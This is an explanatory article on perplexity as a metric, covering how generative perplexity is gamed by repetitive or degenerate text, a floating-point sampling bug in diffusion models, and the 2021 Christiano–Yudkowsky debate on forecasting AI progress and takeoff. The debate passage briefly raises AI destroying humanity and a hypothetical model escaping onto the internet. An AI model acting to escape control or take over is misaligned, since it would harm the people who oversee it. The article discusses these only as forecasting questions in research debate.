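A model can reach an answer through far too many lines of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the sum by sampling. Measuring the answer's probability straight after the question would miss most of what the model gains from reasoning. It is usually easier to let the model answer and check whether it is right.

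Perplexity is more useful for comparing one model before and after a change. Springer and colleagues used it this way, treating a rise in perplexity on web text as a possible sign of lost knowledge. A developer still has to test the model on questions it could answer before to find out whether it has lost knowledge or only changed its style.

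## Judging generated text by its perplexity

In nearly every case so far, the model under test predicted text written by people. Researchers also use perplexity to evaluate text that the model writes itself, by having a second model, the judge, predict it. They call the judge's perplexity on this text generative perplexity and take a low value as a sign of fluent writing.

The swap matters because the loss is a proper scoring rule only when the model under test doesn't influence the text. Suppose the judge assigns exactly the right probabilities to the earlier sentence, which continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that writes "tea" and "coffee" as often as people do has an average loss of 0.88 bits under the judge, and so a generative perplexity of 1.84. A model that always writes "tea" has a loss of 0.51 bits and a generative perplexity of 1.43. The second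 model gets the better score even though its choices are less like people's. When the two models have to predict human text instead, the first has the lower loss.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the general case. Write P for the distribution of human text, R for the model that does the predicting and G for the model that does the writing. The expected losses are

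human text: H(P, R) = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

generated text: H(G, R) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

When R scores human text, R is the model being tested, and its cross-entropy splits as usual into the entropy floor and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With generated text, the test is of G instead, and the first term is G's own entropy, which falls when G's writing becomes less varied.

H(G, R) averages −log R(x) over the texts x that the writer produces, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. So a writer gets the lowest generative perplexity by always producing the judge's single most probable text. Even a perfect copy of the judge would score worse, unless the judge gave every text it could produce the same probability.

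### Good predictions and good writing

Researchers had good reason to score generated text, because perplexity on human text doesn't show how well a model writes. Theis and colleagues made this point about image models in 2015. As *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) summarises their finding, likelihood and sample quality tend to be independent in high dimensions, which for text means long passages.

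A model's perplexity can be a poor guide to the quality of the text it generates, as two simple examples show. The first model uses an excellent language model to generate 1% of its passages and fills the other 99% with random tokens. It gives any passage at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, higher per passage. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, this raises perplexity by less than 0.5%, although 99% of the passages the model generates are gibberish. The second model copies random passages from its training data. Everything it generates reads like human writing, but it gives any new passage a probability of zero, so its perplexity on new text is infinite.

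The first writer is less of a concern when a model continues text it is given. Random tokens would almost never form even a few words of real prose, so after a prompt of that length the writer will almost certainly continue as the excellent model would, not with gibberish. The problem is most serious when a model writes without a prompt, which is how researchers usually test the diffusion models described below.

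### The most probable text is not typical

Even if the judge predicts human text perfectly, its most probable text can look nothing like human text. Suppose a writer completes the tea and coffee sentence 100 times. A search for the most probable sequence would return 100 teas, which has a probability of 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10^16. Any particular sequence with 30 coffees is far less probable, but there are about 3 × 10^25 such sequences, so real sets of 100 completions nearly always contain many coffees.

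In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) searched for high-probability text from GPT-2 Large using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends them token by token. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model attributed the discovery to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities avoided the repetition but produced incoherent text.

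Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model assigns to repeating it again. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried. The tendency to repeat also appears when a model predicts a single word. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), a transformer's predicted next word had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word that people wrote.

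Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages and measured their perplexity with the same model that wrote them. They argued that a good method should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text, rather than as low as possible. Random sampling gave a perplexity above the human level because it occasionally picked a very unlikely token, which led to contexts the model handled badly. Their own method, nucleus sampling, came closest to the human level. It draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. A target perplexity is harder to exploit than a minimum, but a writer could still reach it by mixing very predictable passages with very unpredictable ones.

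### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people's ratings of a sentence change with its probability. They chose 100 sentences to which GPT-2 had given a wide range of probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. If the sentences were 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, ratings peaked at a perplexity of about 7.

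Zhang and colleagues used one prompt about a company that changed its phone menu to push customers towards email. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a jumble of names and broken words, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly copied the prompt. They call the fall in quality at the highest likelihoods the likelihood trap.

For ordinary samples, higher probability is a fair sign of better writing, but above a certain log-probability it becomes a bad sign. The exact position of this turning point is uncertain because it was estimated from only 100 sentences from one model. In the test, fewer than 0.5% of randomly sampled sentences were above it, so a model would hardly ever produce such sentences without a search for probable ones.

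Zhang and colleagues built a method that favoured probable sentences but discarded any whose probability was above the turning point. It still did poorly compared with methods that choose one token at a time.

### A rounding error that improved the score

Generative perplexity became a standard measure for diffusion language models. Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with every position blank and fills in many at once over a series of steps. It can produce the same text in a vast number of ways, and the text's exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, so researchers usually can't calculate the model's exact perplexity on human text.

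Researchers can calculate an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss, but *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gap between this limit and the true loss differs between models. Suppose a left-to-right model has a loss of 3.5 nats. A diffusion model with an upper limit of 3.4 must have a lower loss, but one with a limit of 3.6 could have a higher or lower loss. Two diffusion models can't be ranked with confidence by their limits either.

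Researchers had diffusion models generate texts and measured the texts' perplexity under GPT-2 Large, a score called generative perplexity. By this measure, masked diffusion models seemed to overtake left-to-right models at about 2,000 sampling steps, and at close to 50,000 steps their score fell below 15. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the texts had little variety. In an extreme case, the text consisted largely of the word "lane".

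The problem came from how the program drew random tokens. It added a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and chose the token with the highest total. In theory these random numbers have no upper limit, so even a very unlikely token is sometimes chosen. The program calculated each one as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24, which caps the result at 16.6. With 64 bits, the cap is 36.7.

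The lower cap matters because a diffusion model has to draw at every position in every step, and most draws leave the position blank. In the first of 10,000 steps, each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being filled. If the model gives a rare word a probability of 1 in 10,000, that word should appear there once in 100 million draws. According to the formula that Zheng and colleagues derive, the 32-bit cap makes the rare word about 390 times less likely to appear, but makes a word with a probability of 50% only about 0.1% less likely.

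The effect is much like lowering the temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. It gets worse with more steps, because each step has a smaller chance of filling any position. Left-to-right models aren't noticeably affected, since they draw each token only once.

To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues changed nothing but the random draws. They also measured the variety of words within each text by the entropy of its token frequencies, which is low when a few tokens make up most of the text:

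| Random draws | Generative perplexity | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit cap put back | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Each row averages only eight texts, but the differences are large, and the third row shows that the cap caused them. Correcting the arithmetic made the generative perplexity four times worse. In a wider comparison with 64-bit draws, the masked diffusion models scored around 100 and comparable left-to-right models scored below 40, so the diffusion models' apparent lead had come from the arithmetic error.

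### Reporting entropy as well

Many papers now report entropy alongside generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) plots one against the other, following Zheng and colleagues. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) adds a score from a grammar classifier and notes that neither high nor low entropy alone shows that a text is good.

Even when researchers report entropy alongside generative perplexity, their choice of temperature can change how models rank. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models at several temperatures and found that small changes reversed their ranking, although every setting gave a plausible entropy. They explain this by noting that the log of generative perplexity is the sum of a model's entropy and its divergence from the judge. If the divergence stays the same while entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token,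 generative perplexity drops by about 10% with no real improvement.

One recommendation is to run each model at a range of temperatures, plot perplexity against entropy as a curve, and compare models at equal entropy. In a test of this method, one model did best when compared at the entropy of human text, and another did best when compared at the perplexity of human text. Comparing curves is clearly better than comparing single points, but it assumes that the variety of words within a text indicates how varied the model's whole output is.

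Jiang and colleagues show how badly that assumption can fail. They took passages of real web text and damaged them in several ways, each time making 512 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| A different passage in each text, repeated halfway through | 4.63 | 5.264 |
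| Fragments of unrelated passages joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| A mixture of repetitive texts and randomly joined ones | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The copied passage beats real text on both measures because entropy is calculated within each text, so repeating the same text doesn't lower it. Jiang and colleagues chose the passage because it scores well, but they also prove that for any collection of equally long texts, some mixture of at most three of them has exactly the same generative perplexity and average entropy as the whole collection.

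Franca and Tong also built text generators that use no trained model. The simplest, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Its text had a perplexity of 19.6 and an entropy of 5.93, compared with 17.1 and 5.48 for real text. Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7 and 5.32. Periodic-400 probably does well because GPT-2 is good at continuing a repeated sequence. A 1,024-token sample contains about two and a half passes through the list, so GPT-2 can predict more than half of the text by copying.

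Generative perplexity is somewhat informative about models that were not built to exploit it. Franca and Tong asked nine people to choose between pairs of short extracts from 12 trained models. The rank correlation between generative perplexity and the resulting ratings, calculated from their published figures, is 0.66. The best of their language-model judges, which compared texts directly, reached 0.67. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 300 comparisons.

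The clearest exception is CoBit-M, which had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models but only the ninth-best human rating. It also came last on average across six measures that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. Its texts had become very similar to one another.

Both groups recommend such comparisons between collections because they detect the writer that copies one passage. No score for individual texts can do this, even if a person does the scoring. But the results depend on how the researcher converts texts into numbers. Changing that conversion moved one model in Franca and Tong's comparison from second place to ninth, so Franca and Tong recommend reporting several measures together. One of these is how much the token at each position varies from one text to the next, which is zero for Periodic-400.

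### Fluency scores for steered text

Researchers also use perplexity to check fluency in work on steering, which alters a model's internal activations to push its writing towards a topic or away from toxic language. Too strong a push can ruin the writing, so they often measure the output's perplexity under another model.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity is a good measure of the fluency of generated text. They used prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods to make eight models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots. A large language model rated the fluency of each continuation from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample of about 1,200. Across 48 combinations of model and method, including models left unaltered, the rank correlation between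 perplexity and fluency was 0.

Five of their examples show why:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated many times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A factual sentence about London | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Repetitive text and very simple prose got the lowest perplexities, while a correct but unusual question got the highest. The question's short length also raised its perplexity, because the judge had little context for predicting it. Five texts are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the lack of correlation in the full experiment.

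A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It works here because the steering methods mostly fail by producing repetitive text. Macocco and colleagues suggest that developers might improve their methods by maximising this ratio as well, but that would probably create the same problem in reverse, since a random list of words with no repeats gets a perfect score.

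Macocco and colleagues did not tune the steering to lower perplexity, so their result shows a weak proxy rather than a Goodhart effect. They also accept that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models. But a researcher who chose the steering strength with the lowest perplexity would risk favouring settings that make a model repeat itself.

### Why human text is different

Generative perplexity is the clearest example of a Goodhart effect in this subject because the harm comes from pursuing the score. In the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected, sentences got better as they became more probable, except at the extreme top of the range, where they got worse. This is an extremal Goodhart effect. The 32-bit error is closer to the causal kind, since it lowered the score by removing rare words without improving the writing. Researchers can rarely prove where unlimited optimisation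 of a proxy would lead, but for generative perplexity they can prove that it leads to one text repeated forever.

The same tricks fail when perplexity is measured on human text. Periodic-400 can produce only its list of common tokens, so it gives every human passage zero probability and has infinite perplexity. A model that always copies one passage has infinite perplexity on every other passage.

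Perplexity on human text also doesn't depend on the method used to generate text from the model's probabilities. GPT-2 Large has the same score on held-out web pages whether beam search makes it repeat the name of a university or nucleus sampling makes it write a passable news story. The failures above therefore don't affect the score, but the score can't show which method to use, so developers have to judge the writing separately.

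## The dispute over forecasting AI from perplexity trends

Forecasters like perplexity because pretraining loss has followed a smooth curve while compute grew by many orders of magnitude, whereas most measures of AI change erratically. In late 2021, several researchers argued over whether anyone could use such a curve to predict the abilities of future systems. The debate took place in online chats, which they later published, and in the comments underneath.

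The dispute was mainly between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Christiano thought AI would probably transform the world gradually. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come with little warning, and that progress might look smooth only afterwards, once people knew what to plot.

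Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Although the growth rate stays the same, the year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

### The Penn Treebank line

One commenter on Christiano's side had charted progress on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. The chart dipped visibly at GPT-3, but the commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another one or two years, so GPT-3 was early but not shockingly so. The commenter also suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing GPT-3, but later withdrew the word "marketing".

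The apparent size of the dip depends on which models the chart includes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported a perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank for GPT-3, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model that had not trained on that collection. Loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word, or 16%. Many older records, such as the 51.1 that Krause and colleagues got with dynamic evaluation, came from far smaller models that had trained on Penn Treebank text. A single line through all these scores mixes models that trained on the collection with models that did not, so "one or two years" is a rough figure.

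Gwern, who had set out the scaling hypothesis the year before, replied that the impact of GPT-3 had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The marketing, Gwern argued, had consisted of posting a paper that many early readers found disappointing. People were excited by what the model could do, and no one had known which abilities would appear at which perplexity. In Gwern's view, the scores could not explain why a model at 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless.

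Gwern wrote an imaginary interview with somebody who forecasts AI progress from perplexity. The interviewer asks at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), how large a model must be to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and how much money a further improvement of 0.01 bits will bring in. The forecaster can't answer any of these questions and can only offer to extrapolate the perplexity trend.

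Gwern allowed one exception. A low enough perplexity would show that a model had reached human-level general intelligence, but that warning would come too late to be useful.

This is a good objection to forecasting from loss alone. To predict an ability from a predicted loss, a forecaster needs a second curve that relates the two. Lourie and colleagues found that fewer than half of individual tasks have a second curve smooth enough to extend. In 2021 researchers had barely begun to measure such curves.

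The commenter who had drawn the chart found it a little suspicious that only the smooth trends were easy to measure. The commenter also argued that GPT-3's abilities could hardly refute Christiano, since nobody on his side seemed to have predicted that they were impossible. Another reply was that researchers did study how perplexity relates to other measures, and had found it closely related to people's ratings of Google's chatbot Meena. The commenter asked why Gwern and Yudkowsky, if they expected jumps, didn't pick a rating like that and bet that it would jump.

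Another commenter pointed out that even smooth improvement can surprise people if developers increase model size in large steps. Suppose a model's arithmetic score rises from 5% to 95% as its size grows tenfold. A developer who trains ten models across that range will see gradual improvement, but one whose next model is a hundred times larger than the last will go straight from failure to success. The commenter thought something similar had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. The commenter also noted that no one had made the predictions Gwern asked for, and took this as a sign that they were too hard to make, since they would be extremely valuable.

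OpenAI had, in effect, made a less specific prediction by spending so much on GPT-3. In the September chats, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that researchers had published the scaling laws before GPT-3 and used them to predict its performance. The trend therefore gave useful advance information about how good the model would be overall, but not about which things it would learn to do.

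### When a threshold is known

Both sides accepted that a trend can predict a sudden event if the forecaster knows where the threshold is. The clearest case is games, where Elo ratings measure how likely one player is to beat another. A forecaster can extend the trend in computer ratings to estimate when it will pass the best human's rating. This can predict the change even if computers go from never beating champions to nearly always beating them within a few years.

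Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with Christiano, had used this method. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he says he bet on DeepMind's program AlphaGo to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 in large part because of the trend in computer Go and DeepMind's large increase in spending. Gwern agreed that trends are more informative in games because winning is the actual goal, whereas perplexity is only a proxy.

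The choice of measure was a problem even in Go. In a chat on 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to work out how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's programs had been. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, a later program, was about five years ahead, then changed this to about ten after looking at the Elo figures again. Yudkowsky worried that someone looking back could try one measure after another until the past looked predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before DeepMind's results. That is a fair answer for Go, but no such graph existed for most of the abilities Gwern listed.

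Language models have no agreed milestone equivalent to beating the champion. One commenter imagined a chart of revenue from language models, which would stay at zero for years and then begin to rise shortly after GPT-3. A model with GPT-2's score on the Penn Treebank probably couldn't have earned that money, so perplexity had some connection to commercial value. But to predict when revenue would begin to rise, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance what score a model had to reach before people would pay for it.

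The commenter with the chart replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that the curve would probably be smooth afterwards. This is true, but it leaves unsolved the harder problem of predicting when an ability will first appear. If the concern is that a model might become able to do something dangerous, when it first becomes able to do so matters more than how smoothly its skill grows afterwards.

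### The shell game

Yudkowsky used Gwern's questions to challenge Christiano. He said he cared little whether perplexity stayed smooth, unless somebody knew how it related to the things on Gwern's list. He compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game. When a new ability appears suddenly, they point to a smooth trend underneath it, but then they predict that the visible effects of advanced AI will be smooth as well. Yudkowsky accepted that a smooth trend might turn out to lie beneath every jump, even at the end of the world. But he said we have only one planet to learn from, whereas somebody who had watched AI develop on several others might know where on the trend each jump occurs.

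Christiano replied that he was happy to predict the effects themselves: the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, and its performance on any benchmark in use. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answered that the important events are milestones, which are hard to define in advance. He said it was easy to observe afterwards that GPT-3 had become useful with only a well-written prompt, but he doubted that anyone could have written that down beforehand in a form people could bet on.

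The charge is fair against anyone who infers smooth effects on the world directly from smooth perplexity trends. It mostly doesn't apply to Christiano, who proposed extrapolating benchmarks and revenue directly, and another participant thought Gwern's interview was a caricature for the same reason. But extrapolating revenue has a similar problem, because past sales of existing products are little help in predicting when an entirely new kind of product will start to sell.

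Christiano and Yudkowsky tried hard to find a bet. In another chat that autumn, they and Cotra considered choosing several performance measures and betting on how many would jump above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was wary because he and Christiano would both look at the same recent data before naming their odds, and so would probably name similar ones. Christiano expected any jumps to lead to an argument rather than settle the question. He predicted that no measure people already followed would jump, and that Yudkowsky would instead point to some new application nobody had thought to measure, which Christiano would say wasn't worth much.

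Another commenter defended extrapolation by comparing it to the trend in transistor counts, which doubled about every two years for decades. Someone who extended that trend could have predicted that computing would become extremely cheap and that this would change society, but not the iPhone or the year in which chips would become cheap enough to replace simple switches. The commenter thought low perplexity similarly justified expecting more surprises, though no one could name them. The trend probably couldn't support a stronger claim in 2021, and many sceptics of scaling didn't accept even this one.

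### What belongs on the vertical axis

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued over measures other than perplexity. On 14 September, they discussed whether anyone can measure the speed of AI research at all. Yudkowsky had a vague feeling that progress had been faster between 2015 and 2017 than between 2018 and 2020, but he didn't know what the vertical axis would be on a graph of that progress.

Christiano suggested two measures. The first was how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. The second was how the quality of the results, or the revenue from them, changes when spending is held fixed. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano wondered whether the real difficulty was combining many tasks into one measure that people care about.

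By November, Yudkowsky himself was asking for something like Christiano's first measure. The two were arguing over EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from unusually little practice. Yudkowsky said that a percentage improvement in its score was as meaningless as the percentage by which GPT-3 had lowered GPT-2's loss. He wanted to know how much more practice or computation the previous best program would have needed to match it. Christiano agreed that the amount of practice was the natural unit.

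The advantage of this unit is easy to see with a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A new method that cuts the loss by 5% therefore does as much as multiplying the compute by

(1/0.95)^(1/0.05) ≈ 2.8

and a cut of 16% does as much as multiplying it by about 33. A small percentage can hide a very large saving. But a multiple of compute is still only a cost. It tells a developer what a given loss is worth in processor time, and leaves open what users gain from it.

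Christiano also showed how he would make a forecast without using loss. Asked to predict how good machine translation would be in 2024, he said he would extrapolate from its current quality and rate of improvement. His median guess was real-time translation about as good as a clearly above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting a live conversation between English and Italian. A staged demonstration can't show whether the model met his exact standard, but his guess was at least close.

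### Would GPT-4 seem smarter?

The most specific disagreement about language models came in Shulman and Yudkowsky's chat on 22 September. GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, and Yudkowsky supposed that on Christiano's view somebody should soon spend ten times as much. He added a fourfold gain from better algorithms over two years, for an overall increase of 40 times. Shulman pointed to an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, which gives a factor of 2.8 over two years and an overall increase of just under 30 times. That increase would lower the loss by about 16%, using the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found.

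Yudkowsky said he would not be terribly surprised if benchmark results stayed on trend but GPT-4 did not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman replied that people's impressions of whether a chatbot made sense had correlated well with the benchmarks, and that he expected this to continue.

Yudkowsky had Moore's law in mind. He said people had kept its graphs looking steady by changing what they plotted, while home computers got much faster in the 1990s and hardly any faster in the 2010s. One commenter objected that the original 1965 graphs counted components, not clock speed, and that much of the improvement in the 2010s went into phones and graphics chips. Yudkowsky thought a break was more likely at some point between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Shulman was confident about the next couple of tenfold increases in compute, because the scaling laws had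 already held over eight or nine, but he was not confident about ten more.

Yudkowsky mentioned Goodhart's law in the same conversation, but about parameter counts. He expected somebody to train a useless model with 10 trillion parameters, by some cheap method, just to get the headline. In the chat in which Christiano and colleagues tried to agree on a bet, he was clearer about benchmarks. He said that trends in measures people can game often stay on track but lose their connection with what the measures were supposed to show. He thought people's sense of whether a system is intelligent would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

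Neither remark was about perplexity. Perplexity on new text is harder to game than a parameter count, but Yudkowsky's worry about benchmarks could still apply if perplexity improved because the model got better at predicting things that users don't care about.

A commenter gave a good reason to doubt that this would happen soon. For perplexity to keep falling on schedule while models seemed no smarter, one of two strange coincidences would have to occur. Language might contain many easy patterns between GPT-3's level and real understanding, in just the right quantity to continue the trend. Or GPT-3 might already have learned as much about meaning as such a network can, while extra parameters kept finding other patterns at the same rate as before.

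The second possibility is less strange if models use extra capacity to memorise, as nostalgebraist had suggested. The commenter's argument still seems right about a single generation, because the previous step had given GPT-3 obvious new abilities and nothing suggested that the next would add only trivia.

Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's success was evidence for Christiano's view over his own. But he warned that someone who bets on trends continuing will win small amounts repeatedly and then lose a large amount when a trend stops.

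### What happened with GPT-4

OpenAI made an unusually clean test of the smooth part of the argument. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how its researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own source code, which they had kept out of the training data. They fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where C is the training compute and c is the floor. The largest of these models used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, and it was very accurate.

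The researchers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, using results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This answers part of Gwern's challenge, because the researchers predicted a useful ability and not just a loss. But the method needs smaller models that sometimes succeed, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

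OpenAI acknowledged this limit and gave an example of a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse at hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did very well.

People who used GPT-4 generally found it much smarter than its predecessors. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Shulman's expectation therefore held for that generation, and the outcome that Yudkowsky had said would not surprise him did not occur. Impressions from conversation don't isolate the effect of lower loss, because GPT-4 had also gone through post-training. The exam results are better evidence, because OpenAI found that they came mainly from pretraining.

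### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, *The Information*'s article *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people concluded that the scaling laws had stopped working.

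The reports described how much better the model seemed to the people testing it, but a scaling law predicts loss, so they didn't show that the scaling law had failed. Loss could have followed its curve exactly while the improvement became less useful, or while users stopped noticing it because the older model already handled most of their requests.

A slowdown is also part of the law itself, because each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss above the floor shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase, if the developer divides compute well between model size and data. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 nats above the floor. Ten times the compute would lower it by about 0.07 nats, the next tenfold increase by about 0.05, and the one after that by less than 0.04.

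OpenAI released GPT-4.5, widely reported to be Orion, in February 2025, and described it as a result of scaling up pretraining. In *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the company compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
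| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 improved considerably on GPT-4o, so pretraining was still improving models. But at release it cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and a cheaper model easily beat it at mathematics. OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months.

A forecaster extending the perplexity trend could not have predicted the second result, because training a model to reason changes how it uses its predictions and does not necessarily lower its loss on ordinary text. Gwern and Yudkowsky were right that the smoothness of the curve did not guarantee that the next large gain in ability would come from lowering perplexity further.

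It is harder to say whether Christiano was wrong. In the September chat, Shulman had said he would think Yudkowsky's picture was correct if a local discovery, rather than more spending, caused a huge kink in the loss graphs for automated programming or problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came close to meeting that condition in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

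However, o1 used much more computation for each answer, and other developers had similar models within months. This also fits Christiano's expectation that a large developer would make an expensive product and its rivals would soon copy it. The jump is evidence against a narrow form of gradualism in which every benchmark continues its earlier trend, but it did not produce the sudden and lasting lead that Yudkowsky feared.

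### The Direct Approach

Gwern had granted that perplexity could at least show when a model had reached human level. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu at the research group Epoch tried to calculate how much compute reaching that level would take. Their method, *The Direct Approach*, assumes that a model could replace somebody who writes scientific papers if nobody could tell its papers from real ones.

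Loss is connected to telling texts apart. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true distribution of human text and the model's distribution. The judge reads a passage one token at a time and keeps track of the odds that a human wrote it. If a person did write it, each token raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of L − E, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human text, where L is the model's loss and E is the entropy floor. If the judge begins with even odds and stops at 100 to 1, the number of tokens needed is about

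n = ln 100 / (L − E)

For Chinchilla, L − E is 0.246 nats by the original formula, so an ideal judge would need only about 19 tokens.

People are worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor for how many times more text a person needs. Suppose the factor is 10 and a paper is 5,000 tokens long. To pass as human for the whole paper, a model needs

L − E = 10 × 4.6/5,000 = 0.0092 nats

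With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted exponents, the scaling law makes the loss above the floor proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Reducing that loss from 0.246 to 0.0092 would take about 2 billion times Chinchilla's compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result of such a calculation as an upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate research than imitating papers perfectly. The bound depends heavily on its inputs, as the two published fits to Chinchilla's data show:

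| Scaling law | Chinchilla's loss above the floor | Tokens for an ideal judge | Compute needed, as a multiple of Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.246 nats | 19 | About 2 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.157 nats | 29 | About 8 million |

The two estimates of the compute required differ by a factor of more than 200. The slowdown factor matters even more, because under the first fit, a judge who needed no extra text would multiply the requirement by another 3 million. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, they would reach the first estimate in about 15 years and the second in 11 or 12, a difference of only three or four years.

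A deeper problem is that the loss describes how well a judge does when reading human text, whereas someone judging the model's work reads what the model writes, and the results can be very different. The writer in the previous section that produces only random tokens in 99% of its passages has a loss very close to that of an excellent model, but anyone could tell at once that no human wrote most of its passages. Real models are not built like this, but over long passages they do drift into repetition or confusion that their loss on human text doesn't reveal.

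The calculation also applies the loss on general web text to scientific papers, although the two can have quite different curves. A model could also write convincing papers without being able to do science, because a reader may be unable to tell an invented experimental result from a real one. The method is still a serious attempt to give perplexity a meaningful threshold, which the 2021 debate had lacked. But the threshold is so far from any measured model that small errors in the curve become huge errors in the forecast.

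### Measuring algorithmic progress by perplexity

Christiano's other suggestion, to track how much compute a fixed result requires, became a research project in its own right. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 scores on WikiText and the Penn Treebank from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. In simplified form it is

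L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

where t is the year of publication, and g and h are the rates at which algorithms make each parameter and each token count for more.

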